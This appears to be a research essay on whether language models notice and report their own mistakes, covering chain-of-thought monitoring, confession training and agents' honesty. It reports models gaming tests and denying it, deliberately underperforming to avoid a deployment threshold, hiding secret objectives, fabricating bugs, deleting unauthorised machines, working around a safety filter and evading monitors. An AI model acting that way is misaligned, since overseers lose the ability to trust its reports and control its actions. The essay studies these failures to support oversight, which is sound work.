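- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows the proper standards for the task, such as the rules of logic.

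Soundness is a poor requirement when the goal is to find errors. If a model multiplies a daily total by 30 to get a weekly one, a faithful account of its reasoning has to include that mistake. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because models can reason incorrectly, but still call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first three matter more for finding errors, because an overseer would rather see a bad step the model took than a tidy argument it never used.

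Barez and colleagues are concerned that people already treat the reasoning as an explanation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model had reached its answer. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35. They still recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, as long as people don't treat it as sufficient on its own.

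Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommending that developers read models' reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that this method, like every other known one, will miss some misbehaviour, and want developers to use it alongside the others. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

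The two sides are largely asking different questions. An explanation has to include everything important that produced the answer, while a monitor needs only enough evidence to catch a problem reasonably often. R1-32B's reasoning in the duck problem ends at $20, so it is a poor explanation of the answer of $18, but it contains all the evidence a monitor needs to find the false sum.

*Monitoring Monitorability* measures this usefulness by multiplying two rates:

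g-mean² = (share of real problems flagged) × (share of harmless cases passed).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score, like the detection rates discussed earlier, depends on both the monitor's ability to tell cases apart and its threshold for flagging them. The imaginary reluctant and trigger-happy models had the same sensitivity, but they would score 0.10 and 0.45. A low score could mean that the reasoning contains little evidence or that the monitor is too reluctant to flag it.

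### Why hard problems force a model to write

The main reason to expect useful evidence in the written reasoning is that a model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes the next token. In the standard design, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one below. After the top layer, the model picks a token, and only that token goes back to the bottom layer. If a problem needs a longer chain of calculations than the layers allow, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the text it writes.

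People face a similar limit. Most can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Their notes won't explain how they know that 6 × 7 is 42, but someone else can usually find an error in one of the written rows.

Written reasoning can therefore omit a great deal on easy problems and still contain much of the computation on hard ones. The hint tests are compatible with this, because following a hint such as "the answer is C" takes almost no computation and a model can do it without writing anything. Its failure to mention the hint is little evidence of whether it could do twenty steps of algebra without writing them down.

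The argument has a gap because a model could in principle pass results through the text in a form that people can't read. OpenAI reports that it has not seen evidence of such hidden encoding in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

### Which mistakes would a reader find?

On hard problems, a model has to write down the results it will need later, but it can do so without noting that one of them is wrong. A reader's chances of finding a mistake therefore depend on whether the mistake affects something the model writes, and on what the reader can compare that text with.

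| Mistake | What the reasoning contains | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation in a written step | The wrong figure | The ability to redo the step |
| A false fact recalled from training | The fact, stated as true | An independent source |
| An overlooked case or condition | Nothing about it | A good grasp of the whole problem |
| An answer swayed by a hint or a lean | An argument for the answer | The same question without the hint, or in another form |
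| An error made and repaired between written steps | Only the corrected result | Evidence from outside the text |

Reading the model's written reasoning can be a better way to find wrong calculations than relying on its own report, as the problem about the 52 cows showed. Silent repairs are about as easy to find when they leave a contradiction in the text.

Overlooked cases are harder to spot in the written reasoning. Even if the reasoning faithfully records everything the model considered, a reader still has to think of what the model missed. These cases will probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors, since Zhou and colleagues found them to be typical of strong models. A flag from the model would help here, if the model has any sign that its solution is incomplete.

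Even a careful reader can't detect a lean towards "no" from a single response. Asking both the question and its opposite reveals the lean without relying on the model to report it, but this doubles the number of queries and works only for questions with a natural opposite.

### How much can models work out without writing?

The case for reading a model's written reasoning weakens as models solve harder problems without writing any, and this ability has recently grown a great deal. AISI tests it with mathematics problems, rating each one by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while no model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes.

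The British government has described the same change without giving figures. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Astra "can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to the technology news site The Stack. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

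OpenAI's November 2026 study, which linked this ability to how well the underlying model predicts text, measured prediction by perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)],

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A plausible reason why lower perplexity helps is that human authors skip steps. To predict the number that follows "so the total comes to", a model has to do the sum internally.

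OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites news reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes the hidden state through the same layers several times before picking a token. If the reports are right, Astra can do more computation before it has to write out its reasoning than a standard model with the same number of layers.

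Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models better at nearly everything, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable. draganover asks them to at least publish how perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems their models can solve without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that one of Korbak's co-authors was Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

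Models are also gaining control over what they write. OpenAI found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text from other models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions. Recent models sometimes evade monitoring in tests that push them to do so.

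Even if a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing, its written reasoning is still useful on longer tasks, because an agent that works for hours has to write down plans and results. But a long task consists of many short ones, and a model that can do each of them without writing may record only the outcomes. The 40-minute figure may also not apply to work such as debugging a large program, because mathematics problems are unusually self-contained.

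### More room for silent repair

The more a model does between one written result and the next, the more errors it can make and correct without leaving any trace. For example, 100 solutions of 12 steps each, with errors in 5% of the steps, contain 60 errors. If the model writes down the result of every step, a reader can find all 60, including those the model later repairs. If it writes down only every fourth result, 45 of the errors fall in unwritten steps. If it repairs a third of those before it next writes a result, the reader can find only 45 of the 60.

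Those 15 did not harm the answers. But an overseer deciding whether to trust the model with harder work would overestimate its reliability, and some of the repairs may fail on that work.

Nobody has yet measured this effect. AISI and OpenAI measured what models can solve without written reasoning, not how often they correct themselves while solving. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues, the three R1 models silently repaired planted errors less often, on average, in the harder MATH500 problems than in school arithmetic. This slightly supports the idea that silent repair is easiest where a model can do without its written working, but the difference could also arise because models are more likely to fail at a second attempt when the problem is hard.

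Training may be able to recover some of the lost information. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's output, measured as the mutual information between the two. In their tests, it improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from other models. Bakker and Anwar did not test the reward on silent repair. In the duck problem, it would discourage reasoning that ends at $20 before an answer of $18. R1-32B could satisfy it without mentioning its mistake, either by correcting the sum in its reasoning or by keeping the wrong total and answering $20.

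## Can models be trained to report their own mistakes?

Training can make models much more likely to report mistakes they have information about. It has helped less with mistakes they haven't detected, and in some of those cases the model may contain no sign of the error.

Of the three reasons a model might not report a mistake, a lack of disposition should be the easiest to fix with training. Training should also reduce withholding, provided that honest admissions are rewarded more than successful denials. Lack of access is harder to fix, although a few minutes of training on yes-or-no verdicts seems to have enabled Llama-3.1-8B to draw on information it already had when reporting mistakes.

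### A second output rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to confess. After the model has answered a user, a separate message asks it for a report in three parts:

1. a list of every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
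3. a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A second model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only how the model is trained to confess, so a model that cheats on a task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in.

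They argue that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the second reward. Take a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that works and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Training on the task alone favours cheating. Suppose the model can also fool the confession judge half the time by denying that it cheated. Admitting it then earns more reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. It usually should, because the model can point to the line of code that games the tests, and checking one admission is easier than searching a whole program for faults.

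If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Task | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Tries honestly and reports the result | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt. OpenAI accepts this and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

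### What confession training changed

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. An overseer would also want to know what share of the violations went unconfessed. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of responses, for example, the 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

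In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong, and the judge missed more of the failures as training went on. The confessions still improved over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

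In a published example, the model wrote a letter from a chef who takes up tennis. It acknowledged in its chain of thought that the word counts "may not be exact", and in its confession that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words. But it could have made this confession without remembering anything about writing the letter, by counting the words again. The experiment is good evidence that training can get a model to check its work and admit what it finds, but weaker evidence that the model was reporting an internal sign of error.

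Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model, unlike a separate monitor, can draw on the hidden states from its original answer. They hope to test whether this helps by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with those about another model's answers.

They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say it had failed an objective as a result, and less likely to say it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well, so training had not simply made it readier to admit fault. But a model that said it was unsure before training probably already had some sign of the problem. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in what the model tended to say rather than in what it could detect.

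On one test, the model's confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. More of its confessions to this behaviour counted as failures after training than before. Most of these failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

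### Mistakes the model does not know it made

Barak and colleagues found that the model was less likely to confess when it had broken its instructions out of confusion than when it had done so intentionally. OpenAI likewise reports that in almost all the cases where the model failed to confess, either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake.

This follows from the argument for confessions. A model that rigged a test can point to the line of code that did it. But a model that multiplied a daily total by 30 to get a weekly one, without noticing the error, would honestly report that it followed the instructions. A larger reward for honesty would not change that report, though it might lead the model to check its work more carefully. Confession training therefore helps most with mistakes that the model has noticed or can find by looking again.

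Silent repairs are also hard to catch with confessions, because a confession is mainly about whether the final answer met its objectives. In the duck problem, R1-32B's answer of $18 was correct, so the model could accurately report full compliance without mentioning that its reasoning contained 3 + 4 = 6. It could include the repaired error in its list of uncertainties, but only if it thought the error worth including. A confession would be more useful in the case of the agent that deleted a file and restored it from an old backup, because losing a week of someone's edits breaks an implicit instruction.

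Training can also overcome withholding, at least in the experiments that Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question and then told the truth when the user asked whether its answer was true. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the original and trained models longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when those cost far more, and told them to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always did, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

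This is an impressive change, given that the training conversations had nothing to do with secret objectives. But the objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to stop denying something it could read. It also admitted to the objective whether or not it had carried it out. The experiment shows that training can make a model answer more truthfully, but not that it can make a model notice errors it would otherwise miss.

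### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

A model trained on its own record of right and wrong answers might learn to recognise internal signs of error. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model predicted its accuracy, meaning the probability it would assign to the correct option. The researchers read this prediction from a probe trained together with the model.

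On topics held out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. The confidence the untrained models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04. Some of the improvement may have come from using a probe instead of words.

The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the ones used in training. On less similar questions, they tracked the model's consistency, which is how strongly it favours one option, right or wrong:

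consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M,

where p is the model's probabilities for the M options and H(p) is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks each one equally often.

Suppose we ask three imaginary models which metal conducts electricity best. The right answer is silver.

| | Silver | Copper | Gold | Aluminium | Accuracy | Consistency |
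|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Model that is unsure | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Model with a false belief | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A report based on consistency would reveal the unsure model, but it would rate the model with the false belief as highly as the model that knows. Asking again would not help, because the mistaken model would almost certainly say copper again.

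Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions it almost always got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when the researchers gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again tracked consistency.

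They argue that a model has no direct access to the truth and can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may be unable to detect such errors by introspection. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because the models were small and could not reason in writing. The models also made their predictions before answering, so they couldn't use an evaluation that forms only once an answer exists, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma.

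The result is more encouraging for silent repairs. A model that makes an error and later corrects it has produced two different answers, so its consistency on that step is probably low. This kind of training might therefore help it flag errors it can repair by trying again, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Can training connect internal information to reports?

Some evidence suggests that training can build this connection. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with its uncertainty when it answered the same questions directly. The two already matched better than chance, and further training brought them closer, even when it only taught the model to choose between answering a question and passing it on. After training, the hidden states behind the confidence reports contained more information about the model's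 uncertainty. But the study measured agreement with uncertainty, not with the truth, so this kind of training could leave firmly held false beliefs unreported.

The connection can also form without any training on reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices that matched the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters. Early in training, the model scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for how faithfully it described the preferences behind them. Later, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83.

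The early version could therefore act on information it could not yet report, much as a model does when it repairs an error it can't describe. Experiments that disabled parts of the model suggested that the later version used the preferences five or six layers earlier. This may have left it more layers to turn them into a statement, though the finding may not apply to errors, which differ from preferences.

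### Training on injected errors

A more direct method is to show a model examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four sudokus, and put errors into a fifth of the training solutions. In one example, they changed the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 to 106,252, added "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gave the right sum, 96,252. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

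The models learned to handle injected errors well. The researchers also tested them on natural errors from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
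| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

When Wu and colleagues had their program generate 10,000 possible errors for each faulty multiplication step, it exactly reproduced at least 95% of the models' natural errors, so the errors themselves were of a familiar kind. They conclude that the models failed to generalise because natural errors depend on their context. One reason may be that injected errors fall mostly on steps the model can do, while natural errors fall on steps it gets wrong, so when it checks those steps it may get the same wrong result.

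On multiplication problems, Qwen2.5 showed the reverse of silent repair. In 38% of cases, it reported a mistake and then failed to correct it, sometimes writing the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate processes for calculating a step and checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

Such a report could still be useful to an overseer who can find the right answer some other way. But the researchers always tested the models right after an error, so we don't know how often the models would report a mistake after a correct step. Confession training avoids the mismatch between injected and natural errors because it uses the model's own responses.

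### Training on reflections that the model never writes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a less direct method, counterfactual reflection training. The paper argues that models reason with representations of things they could say. If so, changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted.

The researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through many tasks and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They had the model write a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Then they removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflection without them. They did not ask for reflections in the later tests.

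One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent looks for software bugs, finds none, and creates a fake one by editing the code. Claude had to write a short progress report. The researchers scored the reports from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. Training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, mainly because more reports admitted the fabrication outright instead of leaving a careful reader to work it out.

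The Jacobian lens also showed more words such as "honestly" and "truth" in the trained model's hidden states before it wrote its report. When the researchers suppressed 176 directions linked to words like these, the trained model's average rose again to 0.22, while the original model's average did not change. This is good evidence that the representations added by training caused most of the improvement.

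In a second test, the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to bring in larger fees. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, largely because it more often refused and told the user about the instruction. Suppressing the related words reversed only part of this drop.

The training improved the model's reports, but both tests concerned misconduct that the model could read about in its context. So the tests do not show whether reflection helps a model report a mistake it has missed.

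### Could training produce plausible reports instead of accurate ones?

A judge without an answer key can reward only reports that seem accurate to it. Suppose an error is so subtle that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject an honest explanation 5% of the time. Denying the error then gets an average reward of 0.99 and admitting it gets 0.95, so training favours the denial. The confession experiments do not show this, but the word-count task was unlikely to reveal it because anyone can check an admission by counting the words.

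Two related methods show how training can encourage false reports. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examined systems that describe a model's hidden states in words and earn a reward when a second system can reconstruct those states from the description. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more specific but also made more unsupported claims. The correlation between reconstruction and a measure of these claims was between 0.78 and 0.96 in three models. This shows that a better score can come with less trustworthy text, but the correlation alone does not prove that the reward caused the unsupported claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

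Training a model to report on itself can also lead it to invent things to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested a new method and an earlier one for training models to describe behaviours that researchers had planted in them. The new method produced a correct report 66% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the earlier one. In a control test without a planted behaviour, most of the earlier method's wrong reports described behaviours that the model did not have.

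A better safeguard is to check reports against a measurement of what the model actually did. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes its answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the word. If the answer stays the same, it should not. The reward is

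r = 1 if (explanation mentions the insertion) = (insertion changed the answer), and 0 otherwise.

The researchers first trained two 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families to predict whether an insertion would change their answers. The correlation between predicted and real effects rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when the models explained their answers, they still often failed to mention the insertions that had mattered. Only reinforcement learning with the reward above taught them to do so, with a correlation of up to 0.664 between mention and effect. If half the insertions matter and false mentions are as common as omissions, a correlation of 0.664 means the explanations are right about 83% of the time.

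The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly to new kinds of influence. Llama showed some transfer from random words to phrases expressing a user's opinion, but none in the other direction. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were earning the reward through tricks such as copying the question into every explanation.

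Using the same approach for mistakes would require a reliable record of when the model made one. An answer key can supply this for wrong answers, but not for silent repairs, where the final answer is right. Developers would have to check each step of the model's working or plant errors in it. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on planted errors may still fail to report the ones it makes itself.

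## How far should an overseer rely on a model's report of its own errors?

A model's warning is usually worth following up, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the work is right. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the share of errors the model flags, which an overseer can measure only by finding errors in some other way.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. It flags 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

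| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Flagged tasks are wrong 47% of the time, nearly five times the overall rate of 10%. But unflagged tasks are wrong 6.6% of the time, which is only about a third below the overall rate. An overseer who checked only the flagged tasks would miss 60 of the 100 errors.

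For an error rate e, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f,

P(wrong | no flag) = e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If the model flagged 90% of its errors, the share of unflagged tasks with errors would fall to 1.2% (10 of 865). Eliminating every false alarm instead would hardly help, because 6.3% of unflagged tasks (60 of 960) would still have errors. The absence of a flag is also weaker evidence of correct work on harder tasks. If the model gets 30% of them wrong, the original flagging rates would leave errors in 21% of the unflagged tasks.

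If a model judges its own work leniently, the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that the work is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models often rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own. Suppose this bias makes the model flag only 26% of its errors and 2% of its correct work. It would still distinguish errors from correct work about as well, but with a stricter threshold for saying "wrong", and 7.7% of unflagged tasks would be wrong. A simple precaution is to have the model review the work in a new conversation that doesn't say who wrote it.

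The errors a model fails to flag are also not a random sample of its errors. Suppose half of the 100 errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the model flags 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. It still flags 40% overall, but 45 of the 60 unflagged errors are subtle. A human reviewer who catches 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones would find 50 of the original 100, but only 21 of the 60. If we measure the reviewer's skill on all errors and assume it applies to the unflagged ones, we will overestimate how much the second check adds.

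### What a silent repair costs

Silent repairs can lead an overseer to overrate a model. Suppose two agents both deliver wrong results in 2% of tasks. The first makes a mistake in 2% of tasks and repairs none of them. The second makes a mistake in 20% and silently repairs nine out of ten. An overseer who sees only the results cannot tell the agents apart. If both move to work where only half of repairs succeed, and they make mistakes as often as before, the first will still fail in at most 2% of tasks, while the second will fail in 10%.

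An overseer could learn from the 18 repaired mistakes in every 100 tasks which kinds of task cause trouble and which repairs barely worked. Airlines collect reports of near misses partly for this reason. If the model doesn't report its repairs, the overseer has only the two failures to learn from. An unreported repair can also leave the cause in place. For example, if a model picks a grade for an eye that the published rules do not cover and doesn't report the gap, the next clinic gets the same faulty rules.

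One reasonable objection is that a model shouldn't have to report every mistake it repairs. Its reasoning is partly rough work, and nobody expects a mathematician to report every sum crossed out on scrap paper. If the second agent reported every repair, its overseer would receive 180 notices per 1,000 tasks about mistakes that no longer needed fixing, and could easily miss the notices, at most 20, about errors that did.

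The objection is right about single slips that never leave the reasoning. It is weaker for the number of slips, which distinguishes the two agents and which a developer can record without interrupting anyone. It also fails when a mistake changes something outside the reasoning before the agent repairs it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged accurately that unsaved work on one of the machines might have been lost, but too late to prevent any loss.

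### Errors that agents do not notice

Agents can also pass on errors made by the tools they use. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 167 cases from real e-commerce workflows. In one illustration, a user mainly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A tool that should describe the user's interest as "local sports" returns "blockchain" instead, with no error message.

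The researchers gave each agent a record of the work up to the wrong value and let it finish the task. They also ran each case with the right value, and with a tool that openly failed. They counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it identified the problem and acted on it.

| What the tool returned | Agents that noticed a problem | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The right value | n/a | 72% to 83% |
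| A wrong value, with no warning | 21% to 34% | 28% to 40% |
| An open failure | 47% to 59% | 51% to 56% |

The ranges cover the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most wrong values, and even it missed two-thirds of them.

Noticing a problem often did not lead to recovery. Every case was recoverable, because the tool would give the right value if the agent called it again. Agents that noticed a problem completed 66% of tasks if they called the tool again and 39% if they did not. Part of that difference may be because agents that understood the problem better were more likely to call the tool again. Some agents that did so got usable evidence but then replaced it with their own assumption, or added claims that the evidence did not support.

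Zhang and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check for silent repair. On average, agents noticed 24% of the wrong values and completed 33% of the tasks. Even at the higher success rate of 66%, runs with a noticed problem would account for only 16 of those 33 percentage points, so at least half of the successes came from runs in which the agent pointed out nothing. Most of these successes were probably not repairs, because in 99.6% of the unnoticed runs the agent's latest value from the tool was still wrong. Sometimes the wrong value made no difference. For example, average viewing times of 77 and 64 seconds lead to the same result if the agent only has to check whether the average exceeds 60. In other cases the agent may have relied on other information in the record.

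The errors that agents missed most often also reduced task completion the most. When the tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed 10% of the time and completed 14% of the tasks. When it confused two similar products or people, they noticed 26% of the time and completed 51%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category, such as "blockchain" for a football fan, looks odd only to someone who considers the context.

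When three of the models were told to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to reflect on it before using it, all three noticed more errors. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, went back to the tool more than three times as often. Success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all. The extra warnings in the record would still help a person reading it. These errors were in tools rather than in the models' own reasoning, so the rates may be different for reasoning errors. But an agent that trusts a wrong input has no reason to mention it in its final report.

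### How accurately agents describe their own work

Agents do not always report even the problems they encounter. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents facing obstacles may conceal their failures and sometimes claim to have carried out operations they never performed.

Newer models are much more honest in their reports. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In a test of how honestly models summarise coding work, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task.

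An agent has to notice an error before it can report it, and greater honesty improves only the reporting. If an agent notices a share n of its errors and honestly reports a share r of those, it reports n × r of all its errors. Suppose it notices a third. Raising its honesty from 35% to 95%, roughly the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5, would raise the share of errors it reports from 12% to 32%. Perfect honesty would add less than two points. These figures combine different tests, so they are only an illustration, but they show why the next gains have to come mostly from noticing more errors.

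The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In rare cases it worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

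A model can also sincerely misjudge the quality of its work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for Anthropic's November model, which calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise. The model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing research. A reader can check a claim such as "all tests passed" against the log, but can't check a claim of novelty that way.

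Test results may also make models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a real choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings.

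### What can an overseer add?

The main additions fail in different ways, so an overseer gains more by combining two that miss different errors than by repeating one.

| Addition | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing the task and comparing | Errors that vary from one attempt to the next | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
| A different model as checker | Errors that the second model would not make | Misconceptions that both models share |
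| Outside tests, such as running the code | Any error the test covers, whatever the model believes | Anything the test leaves out |
| A probe | Errors that leave a trace in the hidden states | Firmly held false beliefs |
| A lie detector | Statements that the model takes to be false | Honest mistakes |

Outside tests are the strongest of these where they exist, because they do not depend on what any model knows. In *RITE*, calling the tool again worked as such a test, but if the tool had kept returning the same wrong value, the agent would have needed an independent source. An agent may also be able to tamper with a test, as in the programming example from confession training, so the overseer should keep some tests out of the agent's reach.

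Probes can reveal information that a model's verdict leaves out, although some mostly detect how hard the question is. They also require access to the model's hidden states, which most users of commercial models do not have.

### Redoing the task and comparing the answers

If a model answers the same question in two separate conversations and the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing answers this way is well suited to detecting errors that a model repairs without reporting them. When the second attempt corrects the first, anyone can see the difference, even if the model does not notice it.

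The weakness of comparing two attempts is that the model may make the same mistake again, and the mistakes it repeats are likely to be the ones it did not flag. Suppose that in the first example, a second attempt repeats 45 of the 60 unflagged errors and changes 5% of the unflagged right answers. If the overseer accepts only the unflagged answers on which the two attempts agree, 5.3% of them will still be wrong, compared with 6.6% without the second attempt. If the second attempt repeated only half of the unflagged errors, the figure would be 3.6%.

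More attempts do not necessarily make a model's errors easier to detect. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, used agreement among repeated answers to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's original answer was right. The AUROC was about 0.71 and did not improve as the number of attempts grew to 24.

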